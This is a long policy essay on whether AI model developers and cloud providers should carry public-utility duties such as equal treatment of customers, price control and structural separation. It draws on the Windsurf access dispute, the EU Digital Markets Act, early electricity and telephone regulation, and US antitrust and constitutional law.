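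Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the rules. Congress could assign enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the FCC or a new digital regulator, and could also let state attorneys general and private companies sue.

They say the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. It probably would have, but Anthropic could have argued that a startup about to join OpenAI was not similarly situated to an independent one, or that the shortage of computing power made its decision reasonable. The rule's text also has a gap, because it refers to *customers* that the developer owns or operates, and Claude Code is a product inside Anthropic that buys nothing from it. The rule is clearly meant to cover a developer's own products, so a final law should say so explicitly.

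Ramzanali and Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, wrote a shorter and firmer version in May 2026. It would bar developers from cutting off a customer "because it competes in other areas," slowing down competitors while speeding up their own applications, or using customers' data to copy those customers' products. They think either Congress or state legislatures could pass such rules.

### Price control and separation

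A neutrality rule controls the differences between prices, not their level, so a developer could double its price if it doubled it for everyone.

The rule is harder to apply when the developer's own product competes with its customers' products. Suppose a developer charges every outside company $40 for a million tokens that cost it $15 to supply. It also sells its own coding tool for $30 a month, and each subscriber uses a million tokens a month. The developer earns $15 more per subscriber than the tokens cost it, but a startup that matched the $30 price would lose $10 on each one. Lawyers call this a margin squeeze. It keeps outside companies from competing even though they all pay the same price.

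In January 2026 Anthropic blocked other companies' coding tools from running on its flat-rate subscriptions. People who preferred those tools then had to pay by the token, while a subscription still covered Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code.

A regulator could prevent a squeeze by making the developer charge its own tool $40 in its internal accounts and recover that amount from subscribers. But the regulator would then have to inspect the tool's accounts, and subscribers would probably pay more, at least until competition improved. Enforcing a neutrality rule this way would involve some of the same work as price control.

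Structural separation would avoid this by barring companies that sell model access from owning applications. A developer with no application would have nothing of its own to favor, so the regulator wouldn't have to investigate slow answers or internal prices. Separation would also have kept OpenAI from trying to buy Windsurf, removing both Kaplan's reason for the cut-off and the one the critics suspect.

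Separation would have much greater drawbacks, though. Anthropic would have to give up Claude Code, and OpenAI would have to give up ChatGPT. Developers learn what to improve from running their own products, and a separate company would have to negotiate for changes that one team can now make in an afternoon. The line between a model and an application is also hard to draw, since a basic chatbot is little more than a model with a text box. And separation wouldn't stop a developer from making an exclusive deal with an independent application company, so legislators might need a neutrality rule anyway. Ramzanali and Wheeler don't ask for separation. They say that developers' building applications "is not the problem" and object only to how developers use their control of the models.

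### Cloud computing

The companies that rent computing power to AI developers have the same conflict, because the largest also sell models and own stakes in some of the developers they supply. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an FTC investigation which found that one large cloud company gave a startup lower priority for leading chips so that it could supply its partner, a big AI developer.

Vanderbilt researchers have proposed measures for the cloud that go beyond this conflict. A neutrality rule would stop a cloud company that was short of chips from making a startup wait longest just because the company owned a stake in the startup's rival. Rules requiring rival clouds to work together would address the difficulty of switching. A business that has written its software around one cloud's special features may have to rewrite it to leave, even if the cloud company treats everyone equally.

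Another proposal, to designate clouds as critical infrastructure, mainly concerns reliability. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that a Microsoft outage from November 12 to 14, 2026, disrupted government services, health care, schools and policing. A neutrality rule would not have prevented the outage.

Barring cloud companies from selling models looks more practical than barring model developers from selling chatbots, because the line between renting out computers and selling a model is clearer than the line between a model and a chatbot. But the ban could reduce the money available for AI. If it also stopped cloud companies from owning shares in AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose some of their largest investors.

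### Arguments against a neutrality rule

Telephone service changed slowly enough for regulators to tell whether two customers were getting the same service. AI developers release new models every few months, often test them with a few partners first, and may build a feature for one product before selling it more widely. Each of these choices gives some customers an advantage, and if the law required equal treatment, a developer might delay releases while its lawyers prepared a justification.

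Europe provides some evidence for this concern. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features in the European Union, along with a tool for controlling an iPhone from a Mac, because of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the largest technology companies. The AI features reached European iPhones the next spring. Euronews' *The EU’s DMA* (2026) still associated the law with delayed features and unclear benefits.

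Apple was objecting to a duty to make its devices work with competitors' products, which takes engineering work. The Vanderbilt text would instead require developers to offer similar customers a connection they have already built, and the word "unreasonable" leaves room for limited tests. Still, a developer can't be sure what is reasonable until a regulator or court decides, so delays are most likely in the first few years. Small developers would find this uncertainty hardest to manage, which is another reason to exempt them.

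Opponents can also point out that application developers don't have to rely on one model. Windsurf's users can choose from more than 20, and the company stayed in business for the about six weeks before it announced that it had direct access to Claude again. But few startups can replace their most popular model in less than a week. OpenAI, Google and xAI also compete in coding, so a coding startup that leaves one competitor will often have to buy from another. Startups can avoid this by using open-weight models, but only for work that doesn't need the newest model.

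Some of Windsurf's trouble came from the short notice. A simpler law could require developers to give business customers 60 days' warning before cutting them off, except in cases of fraud or danger, so that startups would have time to find other suppliers. This wouldn't stop less obvious favoritism, such as giving some customers slower answers, but it would be much easier to enforce than an equal-treatment rule because nobody would have to decide which customers were similar.

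Another argument is that ordinary competition law is enough, because authorities can use it to punish actual abuses without burdening everyone else. They can sometimes act fairly quickly. In December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened a case against Meta for barring other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp, where Meta offers its own. By April it had sent Meta revised charges and was considering an interim order to let the assistants back in.

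Most cases take far longer. The law professor Alexandre de Streel writes in *EU Big Tech Laws* (2026) that competition cases often last more than a decade, and that authorities lack the tools to supervise remedies such as making two services work together. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concludes that case-by-case enforcement would have cost more and taken much longer than the Digital Markets Act to produce the same benefits, though the Commission was assessing a law it enforces. Ramzanali and Rajan write that lawsuits would have to proceed against one AI developer at a time.

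Speed is a good argument for a neutrality law, but such a law would be faster only if it came with fast enforcement. Windsurf needed help within days. An ordinary lawsuit under the new law could easily have taken longer than the dispute, so a startup would need a regulator that could restore its access temporarily while investigating. The sample text leaves Congress to write that provision.

The Vanderbilt text is weakest in answering the objection that customers could copy a provider's model. A customer can send a model a very large number of questions and use the answers to train a cheaper imitation, a technique known as distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The text's exceptions for fraud and foreign adversaries would probably let Anthropic block such accounts.

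An American customer that pays its bills and openly develops its own models is a harder case. The exceptions don't mention copying, although the text bars developers from using customers' confidential information to build competing applications. A developer could probably still ban distillation if the ban covered every customer, since that wouldn't be discrimination. But it might want to act against a customer before it had proof of distillation. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic may have worried about Claude's output reaching OpenAI through Windsurf.

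Legislators could add an exception to an equal-treatment rule that lets a developer restrict an account when the developer has evidence that the customer is copying its model, but not just because the customer's owner makes models. Developers would sometimes act too late, since questions sent to train a coding model can look much like ordinary coding work. But without the evidence requirement, any developer could cite the risk of copying to cut off a competitor.

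### Europe's Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act already imposes duties like these on some technology companies. The EU adopted it in 2022, along with the Digital Services Act, which deals with illegal content and risks to society. De Streel argues that both laws share several core features of public utility regulation and may be an emerging form of it, though neither began that way.

The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers," companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. It covers only ten types of service, such as search engines, app stores and cloud computing. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is worth at least €75 billion or has annual EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion, and one of these services has had more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business customers in the EU for three years. A company can rebut the presumption, as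 Microsoft did for its Bing search engine by showing that few people relied on it.

De Streel counts 22 duties for gatekeepers in the EU's Digital Markets Act. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above competitors' or tie certain services together, and they must let customers take their data elsewhere. These rules resemble a public utility's neutrality and access duties, but the Act doesn't set a gatekeeper's overall prices or require universal service. The Commission can order a break-up only if a company violates the law at least three times in eight years. The EU's approach is therefore close to the Vanderbilt approach, but it has a more detailed list of duties and a size threshold.

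Cloud computing was on the Act's original list, but the Act did not cover any cloud service until recently because cloud companies sell mostly through contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. On December 8, 2026, the Commission used its power to designate companies below the thresholds and named Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* says that proprietary technical features make it hard for businesses to leave, and that heavy investment in AI reinforces the two companies' position.

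Amazon and Microsoft have six months to comply and can be fined up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue if they don't. Kirkwood expects the most important duties to be letting users switch between software services on the gatekeepers' clouds and letting them transfer data continuously. Few of the other duties suit cloud computing, and the Commission is still investigating whether the Act needs changes for it. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the duty to work with rival services could extend to the cloud (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations*). Amazon plans to appeal, and Microsoft has complained that the Commission left out Google Cloud (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*).

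So far, the Act applies to AI only indirectly. In April 2026 the Commission decided not to propose adding generative AI to the Act's list of services, though it will consider whether some AI products count as "virtual assistants," a category already on the list. It can also regulate AI through services it has already designated. In July it ordered Google to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android phones as Google's own Gemini by June 2027, and to share anonymized search data with competitors by the end of 2026, according to Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026).

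The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act on August 31, but that law doesn't require equal treatment of business customers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say a gatekeeper designation for ChatGPT is now conceivable, although the test for that would be harder to meet.

Even that would cover ChatGPT as a search engine, not the API through which OpenAI sells its models to other businesses. The cloud designations might cover some model sales to businesses, since Amazon and Microsoft offer other developers' models through their clouds, but they place no duties on Anthropic or OpenAI. A European startup that lost its direct access to Claude, as Windsurf did, would still have to rely on its contract or general competition law.

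## Would utility status benefit the AI companies?

Most of the duties described so far would restrict AI companies. But in the early twentieth century, leaders of the American electricity and telephone industries campaigned for utility regulation because it also protected them from competition. AI companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centers and might want similar protection. The rules most writers propose for AI would give them very little protection of this kind.

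### The traditional bargain

Under the traditional "regulatory compact," as the Ontario Energy Board describes it, a utility agreed to serve everyone in its territory at regulated prices. In exchange, it received the exclusive right to serve that territory and a chance to recover its costs and earn a return.

Both the company and its customers can gain, because a safer business can raise money more cheaply. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build a network. Lenders who fear that a rival will build another one might want 9 percent interest, or $900 million a year. If the law keeps rivals out, they might accept 6 percent, or $600 million. A regulator could then lower customers' bills by $300 million a year. But customers would lose any savings that a competitor would have brought, and they would depend on the regulator to notice if the company became wasteful.

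### Samuel Insull and electricity

Samuel Insull, who ran the Chicago Edison company, proposed this bargain to the industry's trade association on June 7, 1898. Competition, he said, "frightens the investor" and makes capital expensive. In the extracts reprinted in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *1898's Historic Speech*, he asked for "exclusive control of a given territory" and offered in return to let public bodies set charges at "cost plus a reasonable profit." The more certain the protection, he argued, the lower the interest rate and the price of electricity.

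Most of Insull's fellow executives disliked the idea of state regulation at first. *The Origins of Political Electricity* (Bradley, 1996) attributes their change of mind to fear of public ownership. The number of city-owned electricity systems had grown from about 100 in 1890 to 728 in 1900, and it more than doubled by 1910. In 1907 a committee led by Insull warned that the waste of competition would make the public demand city ownership, and the association endorsed state regulation as the lesser evil. Insull also faced potential competition in Chicago, where about 45 firms had the legal right to sell electricity that year.

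The National Civic Federation, which brought together business, labor and academic leaders, recommended regulated monopoly in a large study the same year. *Using Public Policy-Making to Lock-In an Industry Structure* (McGuire and Granovetter, 1999) draws on the federation's records and argues that utility leaders used their connections and resources to influence a supposedly objective inquiry. John Commons, an economist who had worked with Insull on the study, then drafted Wisconsin's 1907 utility law, which became a model for other states. The law let a commission set rates and decide whether a new company could enter the market. By 1915, 33 states had commissions that regulated electricity.

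Insull got much of what he wanted. In 1917 he noted that commissions had approved about 90 percent of requests for higher rates, though wartime inflation was raising costs. But in 1919 he said that regulation in Illinois was in crisis. He also sometimes wondered whether regulation might "check enterprise" and leave managers satisfied with what they had.

Insull's companies kept growing, and by 1929 they apparently controlled about an eighth of the country's electricity, the historian Harold Platt says in PBS's *Interview with Loyola University Professor Harold Platt for Program Two*. Insull owned them through layers of heavily indebted holding companies, which collapsed in 1932. State commissions oversaw the local utilities but had little power over the companies that owned them. In 1935 Congress passed a law to break up the largest groups.

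### Theodore Vail and the telephone

Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, competed with thousands of independent telephone companies that had entered the business after Alexander Graham Bell's patents expired. Rival networks in the same town usually did not connect, so a shop that wanted to reach everyone needed two telephones.

In AT&T's 1907 annual report, Vail proposed "one system, one policy, universal service." Mueller's *Universal Service* (1997) shows that "universal service" meant every telephone user should be able to call every other, and did not yet mean subsidies for poor or rural customers. Vail argued that a telephone becomes more valuable as it reaches more people, and that only a single company could run such a network well. He accepted public control of rates and service as the substitute for competition.

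The independent telephone companies replied that competition had already made telephones more useful, even for businesses that had to subscribe to two networks. In Indianapolis, a business paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 other subscribers. After a rival entered, subscribing to both networks cost $94 and reached 21,000, about nine times as many people for 31 percent more.

AT&T could also have connected its lines to its competitors', so that people could call each other without a monopoly. Vail said that forcing AT&T to do this would confiscate its property. He did offer connections to many independents that served places AT&T did not, which won them away from the rival system. Mueller argues that AT&T deliberately withheld connection from its direct competitors until it had won support for regulated monopoly.

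In 1913 AT&T settled an antitrust dispute with the federal government by agreeing to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, connect competitors to its network and give up as many lines as it acquired. *When did telecommunications regulation take root?*, published by the Mackinac Center, a free-market research group, says AT&T still tightened its hold on the largest markets under these terms. In 1921 Congress made it easier for competing telephone companies to merge.

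Vail's best argument does not apply to AI. A ChatGPT user loses nothing if a colleague uses Claude, because they can still email each other the results. Insull's argument about the cost of capital fits AI much better.

### Did customers benefit?

*What Can Regulators Regulate?* (Stigler and Friedland, 1962) was the first statistical test of whether regulation kept electricity prices down, as most economists had assumed for decades. About a third of the states still had no commission regulating electricity in the early 1920s, so Stigler and Friedland could compare prices in states with and without regulation. They adjusted for incomes, the size of the urban population, fuel prices and the availability of cheap hydroelectric power. Prices in regulated states differed by less than 5 percent from those elsewhere, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

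The study changed how economists thought about regulation, but its main number was wrong. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, reran the analysis on the original data and explained the errors in Chicago Booth Review (1993). Stigler and Friedland had entered the regulation variable incorrectly and used the wrong kind of logarithm. The corrected figures imply that regulation cut prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half. The estimate was still too imprecise to rule out chance, so it is weak evidence that regulation helped customers, but it doesn't show that regulation had no effect.

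The study was also comparing two kinds of regulation, because states without a commission usually left regulation to cities, which set conditions when they let a company use the streets. In 1978 the economist Gregg Jarrell looked at what happened when states took over. In 1912, before most states had done so, prices were 46 percent lower in the states that would soon adopt state regulation than in those that would adopt it later. By 1917 prices in the early-adopting states had fallen more slowly than elsewhere, and their utilities' profits had risen. Jarrell concluded that the utilities had wanted relief from low prices. Bradley, who favors free markets, uses this finding to argue that the industry was not a natural monopoly, since a natural monopolist could have kept rivals out by charging less.

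Low prices can also mean that companies are not earning enough to expand. Later studies summarized in Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* found that states regulated electric utilities earlier if they were short of generating capacity or if few homes had electricity. Corrupt city governments could threaten a company's franchise once it had built a power station. If state commissions removed that danger, customers might have paid more in return for a faster-growing supply.

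The evidence on investment does not support this more favorable account. Thomas Lyon and Nathan Wilson (2012) found that utilities' capacity grew more slowly under state regulation between 1902 and 1937. In *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation*, Hausman and Neufeld (2002) tested Insull's promise of cheaper capital using data on company bonds from 1910 to 1919, and found that regulation lowered utilities' borrowing costs only slightly.

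By the 1970s many economists thought regulators usually served the industries they were supposed to control, a problem known as regulatory capture. Stigler gave the best-known explanation in 1971. If a rule adds $5 a year to the bills of 10 million customers, the company gains $50 million and has good reason to spend heavily lobbying for it, while hardly any customer will take an afternoon to fight a $5 increase. Peltzman and others later broadened the theory, because regulators also respond to other organized groups. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that Stigler's own evidence did not rule out that regulators were serving the public.

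An AI regulator would hear from more than one organized group. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from a small share of its customers, and many of those could afford their own lobbyists. A regulator might therefore protect large business customers reasonably well and pay less attention to individual subscribers or to companies that don't exist yet.

Sitaraman thinks that a benefit to the company does not prove that the company captured the regulator, since faster construction was one of utility law's goals. That is a fair point about motives, but a policy meant to promote growth should also achieve it, and Lyon and Wilson found slower investment. A legislature that gave AI companies protection to speed up construction should therefore be able to withdraw it if they did not build.

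### Bidding for the right to serve

Harold Demsetz, another Chicago economist, questioned whether even a natural monopoly needs a price regulator. In *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968), he argued that companies could compete for the right to serve the market. A city, for example, could award the right to supply electricity to whichever company promised the lowest price. If there were enough bidders and they did not collude, the winner could not charge much more than its costs.

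Something similar occasionally happened without a city organizing it. Bradley cites Jarrell's account of a newcomer that signed up an existing utility's customers at lower rates before building anything. The newcomer then offered either to sell those contracts to the utility or to buy the utility's plant.

The difficulty comes after the auction. In 1976 the economist Oliver Williamson studied a cable television franchise in Oakland, California, where the winning bidder fell behind schedule and asked for easier terms. The city renegotiated because starting again would have been slow and expensive. The existing supplier also has an advantage when a long contract comes up for renewal, because it already owns the network and knows what it costs to run.

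Bidding could suit some public purchases of AI. Suppose a state wants a tutoring service for a million students, and three developers offer it for $6, $5 and $4 a month per student. The lowest bid would cost $48 million a year, and the state would not have to work out how much of the cost of training a model to charge to schools. The developers would not need to lay wires, so replacing the winner would be easier than replacing a cable company. But the state would have to describe the quality it wanted and keep that description up to date. A one-year contract with regular tests would help, although frequent changes would tire teachers.

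### OpenAI and the "backstop"

OpenAI came closest to Insull's argument in November 2025, when Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that she hoped banks, private investors and perhaps governments would help pay for data centers. A government "backstop," or guarantee, would lower the cost of borrowing and let a company borrow more for each dollar its shareholders invested. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop* reports that Friar replied "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips.

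Late that night she wrote that OpenAI "is not seeking a government backstop" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point," according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Altman wrote the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories. US officials said there were no plans for a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

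A few weeks earlier, on October 17, the economist Tyler Cowen had asked Altman whether AI companies would need the federal government to help insure them, as it does nuclear power plants. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman said that when something becomes big enough, the government is in effect "the insurer of last resort," as in past financial crises. He did not expect it to write AI companies' insurance policies, and he agreed when Cowen said he did not want the government to become the insurer of *first* resort. Altman was predicting what governments do in a disaster, whereas Friar had described a way to make loans cheaper.

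Gizmodo connected both remarks to Altman's March 2026 comparison of intelligence to electricity and water. It interpreted the comparison as a tacit acknowledgment that the government would have to subsidize intelligence, as it does other utilities. It also presented Altman's insurance remark as an echo of Friar's, although Altman had spoken first and about something else.

Altman's words in March do not support this reading, since he asked for no subsidy and expected customers to pay by the meter. Comparing AI to a utility does not imply a subsidy either, because a typical American electricity company covers most of its costs from customers' bills. Governments have subsidized particular parts of the business, such as power lines to farms.

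OpenAI's other statements are better evidence for Gizmodo's suspicion. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) lists requests OpenAI made before Friar spoke. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" to support companies building AI infrastructure. That October, it asked for a semiconductor tax credit to be extended to more of the AI supply chain. Friar's retraction therefore ruled out a guarantee for OpenAI's own commitments but not public support in general.

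A federal guarantee would also be a better deal for the company than Insull's bargain. In the earlier example, a guarantee might save a developer the same $300 million a year in interest. Without price control, the developer could keep the savings, while taxpayers would owe the lenders if the developer failed. In *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, Wheeler (2025) asked what the public should expect in return, which in Insull's bargain was regulated prices.

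Private companies can also guarantee the financing for data centers. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that two smaller companies are using bank loans to build an $8 billion data center that will serve Anthropic, and that Google, an investor in Anthropic, has guaranteed the financing. If investors who know the business will take such risks, the case for asking taxpayers to take them is weaker.

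### Protection from new competitors

Under the traditional bargain, utilities' lower borrowing costs depended on keeping competitors out. Under laws like Wisconsin's, a new electricity company needed a "certificate of public convenience and necessity." To get one, it had to persuade the commission that the public needed another supplier, and existing companies could argue against it.

A rule like that would have done great harm in AI. In early 2023 OpenAI was well ahead of competitors, and a commission might reasonably have decided that another general-purpose model would only duplicate the cost of training. It could then have turned away xAI and DeepSeek, both founded that year, and perhaps Anthropic, which had just released its first Claude model. Customers would have missed much of the competition that later pushed prices down.

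Open-weight models would be especially hard to fit into such a system. A developer's exclusive right to serve the market would have little value unless the law also restricted publishing models or selling access to them. Even then, people would still have the copies they had already downloaded, and Chinese developers could keep publishing new models. The restriction would therefore mainly stop law-abiding American companies from offering a cheaper alternative.

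Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems, but that the rules should not hold back startups or open-source projects. A safety license depends on whether a model is dangerous, not on whether the market has room for it. But licensing can still protect large companies if it is expensive. A compliance program costing $5 million a year would take half the revenue of a startup that earned $10 million, but less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic's at its current rate. Legislators could reduce this effect by applying the rules only to the most capable models or the largest companies.

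A developer that expects to stay ahead has little reason to accept the full bargain, which would let a regulator limit its profits. The bargain would be more attractive to a developer that has committed to buying computing power for years while its customers can leave at any time, as Anthropic's can. No leading developer appears to have asked for an exclusive market.

The main American proposals do not offer developers a protected market either. Ramzanali lists limits on entry among the traditional tools of utility law, but for foundation models he suggests only equal treatment of customers and rules to make rival systems work together. Developers would take on some of a utility's duties without getting an assured return.

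AI companies could gain more from regulation of their suppliers than from utility status of their own, because a neutrality rule for cloud companies would protect Anthropic and OpenAI in a shortage of computing power. A developer might therefore sensibly support utility rules for the cloud and oppose them for models, just as Illinois farmers wanted the state to regulate grain elevators but not farms.

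### If AI investment collapses

Ramzanali's March 2026 paper sets out what Congress should do if spending on AI turns out to have been far too high. He cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that companies will invest $5 trillion in AI infrastructure over five years and would need $650 billion in annual revenue to justify the investment. In 2025 OpenAI took in $13 billion and Anthropic $4 billion.

Revenue has grown much faster than those figures suggested. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic alone would bring in about a tenth of J.P. Morgan's target in a year, and other companies also earn revenue from AI. But Anthropic's spending commitments have grown as well, so a collapse remains possible.

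Ramzanali opposes a bailout of AI companies, related technology companies or their lenders. He would instead let governments buy data centers cheaply from bankrupt owners and turn them into a public cloud. The national laboratories, which already run large computers for research, could manage some of the data centers. If the government did give the companies or their lenders money, he would want the public to get something of similar value in return, such as shares.

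He warns that governments should not bid up the price. If a failed data center would sell for $2 billion and the government paid $5 billion, the extra $3 billion would bail out its lenders. The government would also have to look carefully at what it was buying, because the building and its power connection might be useful for decades but the chips for only a few years.

Ramzanali would pair the public cloud with utility-style rules for models, cloud computing and chips, enforced by a new agency. He would also bar companies that make AI software from owning data centers or chip businesses, a structural separation modeled on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which split commercial banks from investment banks. Alphabet, for example, would have to sell Google Cloud. OpenAI would have to leave its data center ventures but could keep both its models and ChatGPT, because Ramzanali thinks models and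 applications may be too hard to separate for now.

The separation is meant to stop chip and cloud companies from financing their own customers, which can make demand look stronger than it is. It might well make another bubble less likely. But forcing companies to sell data centers just after a crash would add to the number already for sale when few buyers had money. Congress could avoid this by passing the rule soon and giving companies several years to comply.

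*Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argues that technology companies are not "too big to fail" in the way that banks were, and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. Ramzanali, by contrast, argues that the losses would spread because life insurers and pension funds have helped finance data centers. Their exposure may justify protecting pensioners, but it does not require saving the developer's shareholders.

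Customers may also need the service to continue after the company fails, and there is precedent for this in utility law. When the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt in 1970, court-appointed trustees kept its trains running while its investors took heavy losses. A similar procedure could keep a failed developer's models available long enough for hospitals and businesses to switch. This might be expensive, since Congress spent billions of dollars on Conrail, the company that took over most of Penn Central's lines.

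## What does present law allow, and what have lawmakers proposed?

No American regulator could impose the main duties of a public utility on AI companies today. Agencies can control prices and service only in the industries their statutes cover, and AI isn't one of them. Congress or a state legislature would have to pass a new law, which courts would then test against the Constitution. The major bills now in Congress deal with dangerous models rather than utility duties.

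### What regulators can do now

The Communications Act lets the FCC treat a company as a common carrier only for telecommunications, which means transmitting customers' information. A developer whose model reviews a customer's contract is not transmitting it to anyone. The Sixth Circuit has held that even broadband is an information service rather than telecommunications, so the FCC would have very little chance of defending common-carrier rules for chatbots.

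The FCC can regulate some uses of AI on telephone networks. In February 2024, for example, it ruled that federal limits on robocalls apply to calls with AI-generated voices. But this authority does not let it control what a developer charges for tokens.

State utility commissions have a similar problem. California's Public Utilities Code lists the businesses that the state's commission regulates, including companies that supply gas, electricity, water, heat and telephone service. The commission can't add AI developers to the list, but the legislature could, much as Connecticut once added telephones to its telegraph law.

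Commissions have some influence over AI companies as buyers of electricity. In July 2025 Ohio's commission ordered large new data centers in one utility's territory to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The rule keeps other electricity customers from paying for power lines that a data center turns out not to need, but it does not protect people who buy AI from the data center.

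The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair competition and on unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. It could act against a developer that secretly replaced a paid model with a cheaper one. But it can't set rates, and its power to write general competition rules is doubtful. In August 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down the FTC's ban on most noncompete agreements, ruling that the agency had no authority to make such a rule. The FTC later dropped its appeal.

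Legislators would also have to be careful about where they put a new law, because the FTC Act exempts common carriers subject to the Communications Act. If Congress made AI developers common carriers under the Communications Act, it could accidentally remove part of their business from the FTC's authority.

### Competition law

Antitrust law applies to AI companies, but it rarely imposes duties like a utility's. A monopolist may charge a high price if it got and kept its monopoly lawfully. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a company usually has no antitrust duty to help its competitors. Justice Scalia wrote that forced sharing would require judges to act as "central planners" who set prices and terms, a role for which they are poorly suited.

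The Court made a narrow exception in 1985, when it upheld a verdict against a company that owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and had stopped selling a joint ticket with the fourth. The company had refused to sell its competitor lift tickets even at full retail price, apparently to drive skiers away from the competitor. Windsurf could have made a similar argument when Anthropic cut off most of its capacity, because Windsurf was willing to pay. But it would also have had to show that Anthropic had a monopoly or was close to getting one, and Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share of business use at only 32 percent that summer.

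A margin squeeze, in which a developer undercuts the products of customers who have to buy its tokens, would usually be lawful too. In 2009 the Court rejected such a claim against AT&T by internet providers that bought its lines, because antitrust law did not require AT&T to deal with them. The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 bans some price differences between competing buyers, but courts apply it only to goods, and access to a model over the internet is probably a service.

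Judges can go much further once a company has lost an antitrust case. Ramzanali cites research by Sitaraman on antitrust judges who borrowed nondiscrimination rules and other remedies from public utility law. In 1912, for example, the Supreme Court ordered the railroads that controlled the bridges and terminals at St. Louis to let other railroads use them on fair terms. In September 2025 a federal judge who had found that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He also banned exclusive deals for distributing its Gemini AI app. An AI developer could face similar orders, but only after someone proved that it had broken the law, which can take years.

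### Compensation for controlled prices

Congress or a state could pass a stricter law, but not one that confiscates a company's investment. The *Hope* decision protects a regulated company's ability to attract capital, and courts have applied the same principle outside traditional utilities.

In 1988 California voters approved Proposition 103, which ordered many insurers, including car insurers, to cut their rates by at least 20 percent. For the first year, an insurer could charge more only if it was in danger of insolvency. The California Supreme Court upheld the cut but struck down the insolvency test, because an insurer could earn much less than a fair return without being close to bankruptcy. A law that cut AI prices by 20 percent would therefore need to let developers apply for higher prices. A court would look at the law's effect on the whole company, so a loss on one model would not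 usually be enough to show that the price was unfairly low. But a fair return would be hard to define for a developer that loses money mainly because it spends so much on its next model.

A duty to serve also raises a property question. Michigan once tried to make a trucker who hauled car bodies to Ohio under private contracts accept business from everyone. In 1925 the Supreme Court held that a state could not turn a private carrier into a common carrier without paying compensation. The Court decided the case before *Nebbia*, when it was much more hostile to economic regulation. The decision would help OpenAI less than it helped the trucker, because OpenAI already sells to almost anyone who accepts its terms. A developer that supplied its best model only to a few partners would have a stronger claim.

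### Free speech

The Supreme Court's main guidance on how the First Amendment limits such laws is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida's and Texas's social media laws. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered. For example, the laws might apply to private messages as well as to the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube, and the First Amendment might protect a company's choices about one more than the other.

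Justice Kagan wrote for the majority in *Moody* that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts in a feed under its own standards, and that a state may not interfere just because it wants a better balance of views. She did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that depends only on how users behave. Justice Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool decides what is hateful. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, thought the states' common-carrier argument deserved serious attention. *Moody* therefore does not settle whether common-carrier laws for AI are constitutional.

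Courts have said less about whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's own words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked extensively with one of its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's output was protected. A federal trial judge in Florida let most of the lawsuit continue and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges don't have to follow it.

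A careful legislator would assume that courts will eventually protect at least some AI output as speech. Lawmakers could still regulate how companies sell it. In a 2017 case about credit card surcharges, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a law making every New York deli charge $10 for a sandwich would regulate conduct, not speech. A maximum price per token looks much like that sandwich law.

An equal-treatment rule also has a useful precedent. In 1997 the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a federal law that made cable companies carry local television stations. Cable companies have speech rights, but the law did not depend on what the stations said, and each company controlled the cable connection into its customers' homes. To justify a similar rule for AI, Congress would need evidence that developers have comparable power over their business customers.

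A duty to answer every lawful request would be much harder to defend. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a website designer create wedding websites expressing messages she opposed. A developer that didn't want its model to write propaganda could make a similar argument. A law that required the developer to accept any business as a customer, but let the model refuse particular requests, would avoid most of this problem.

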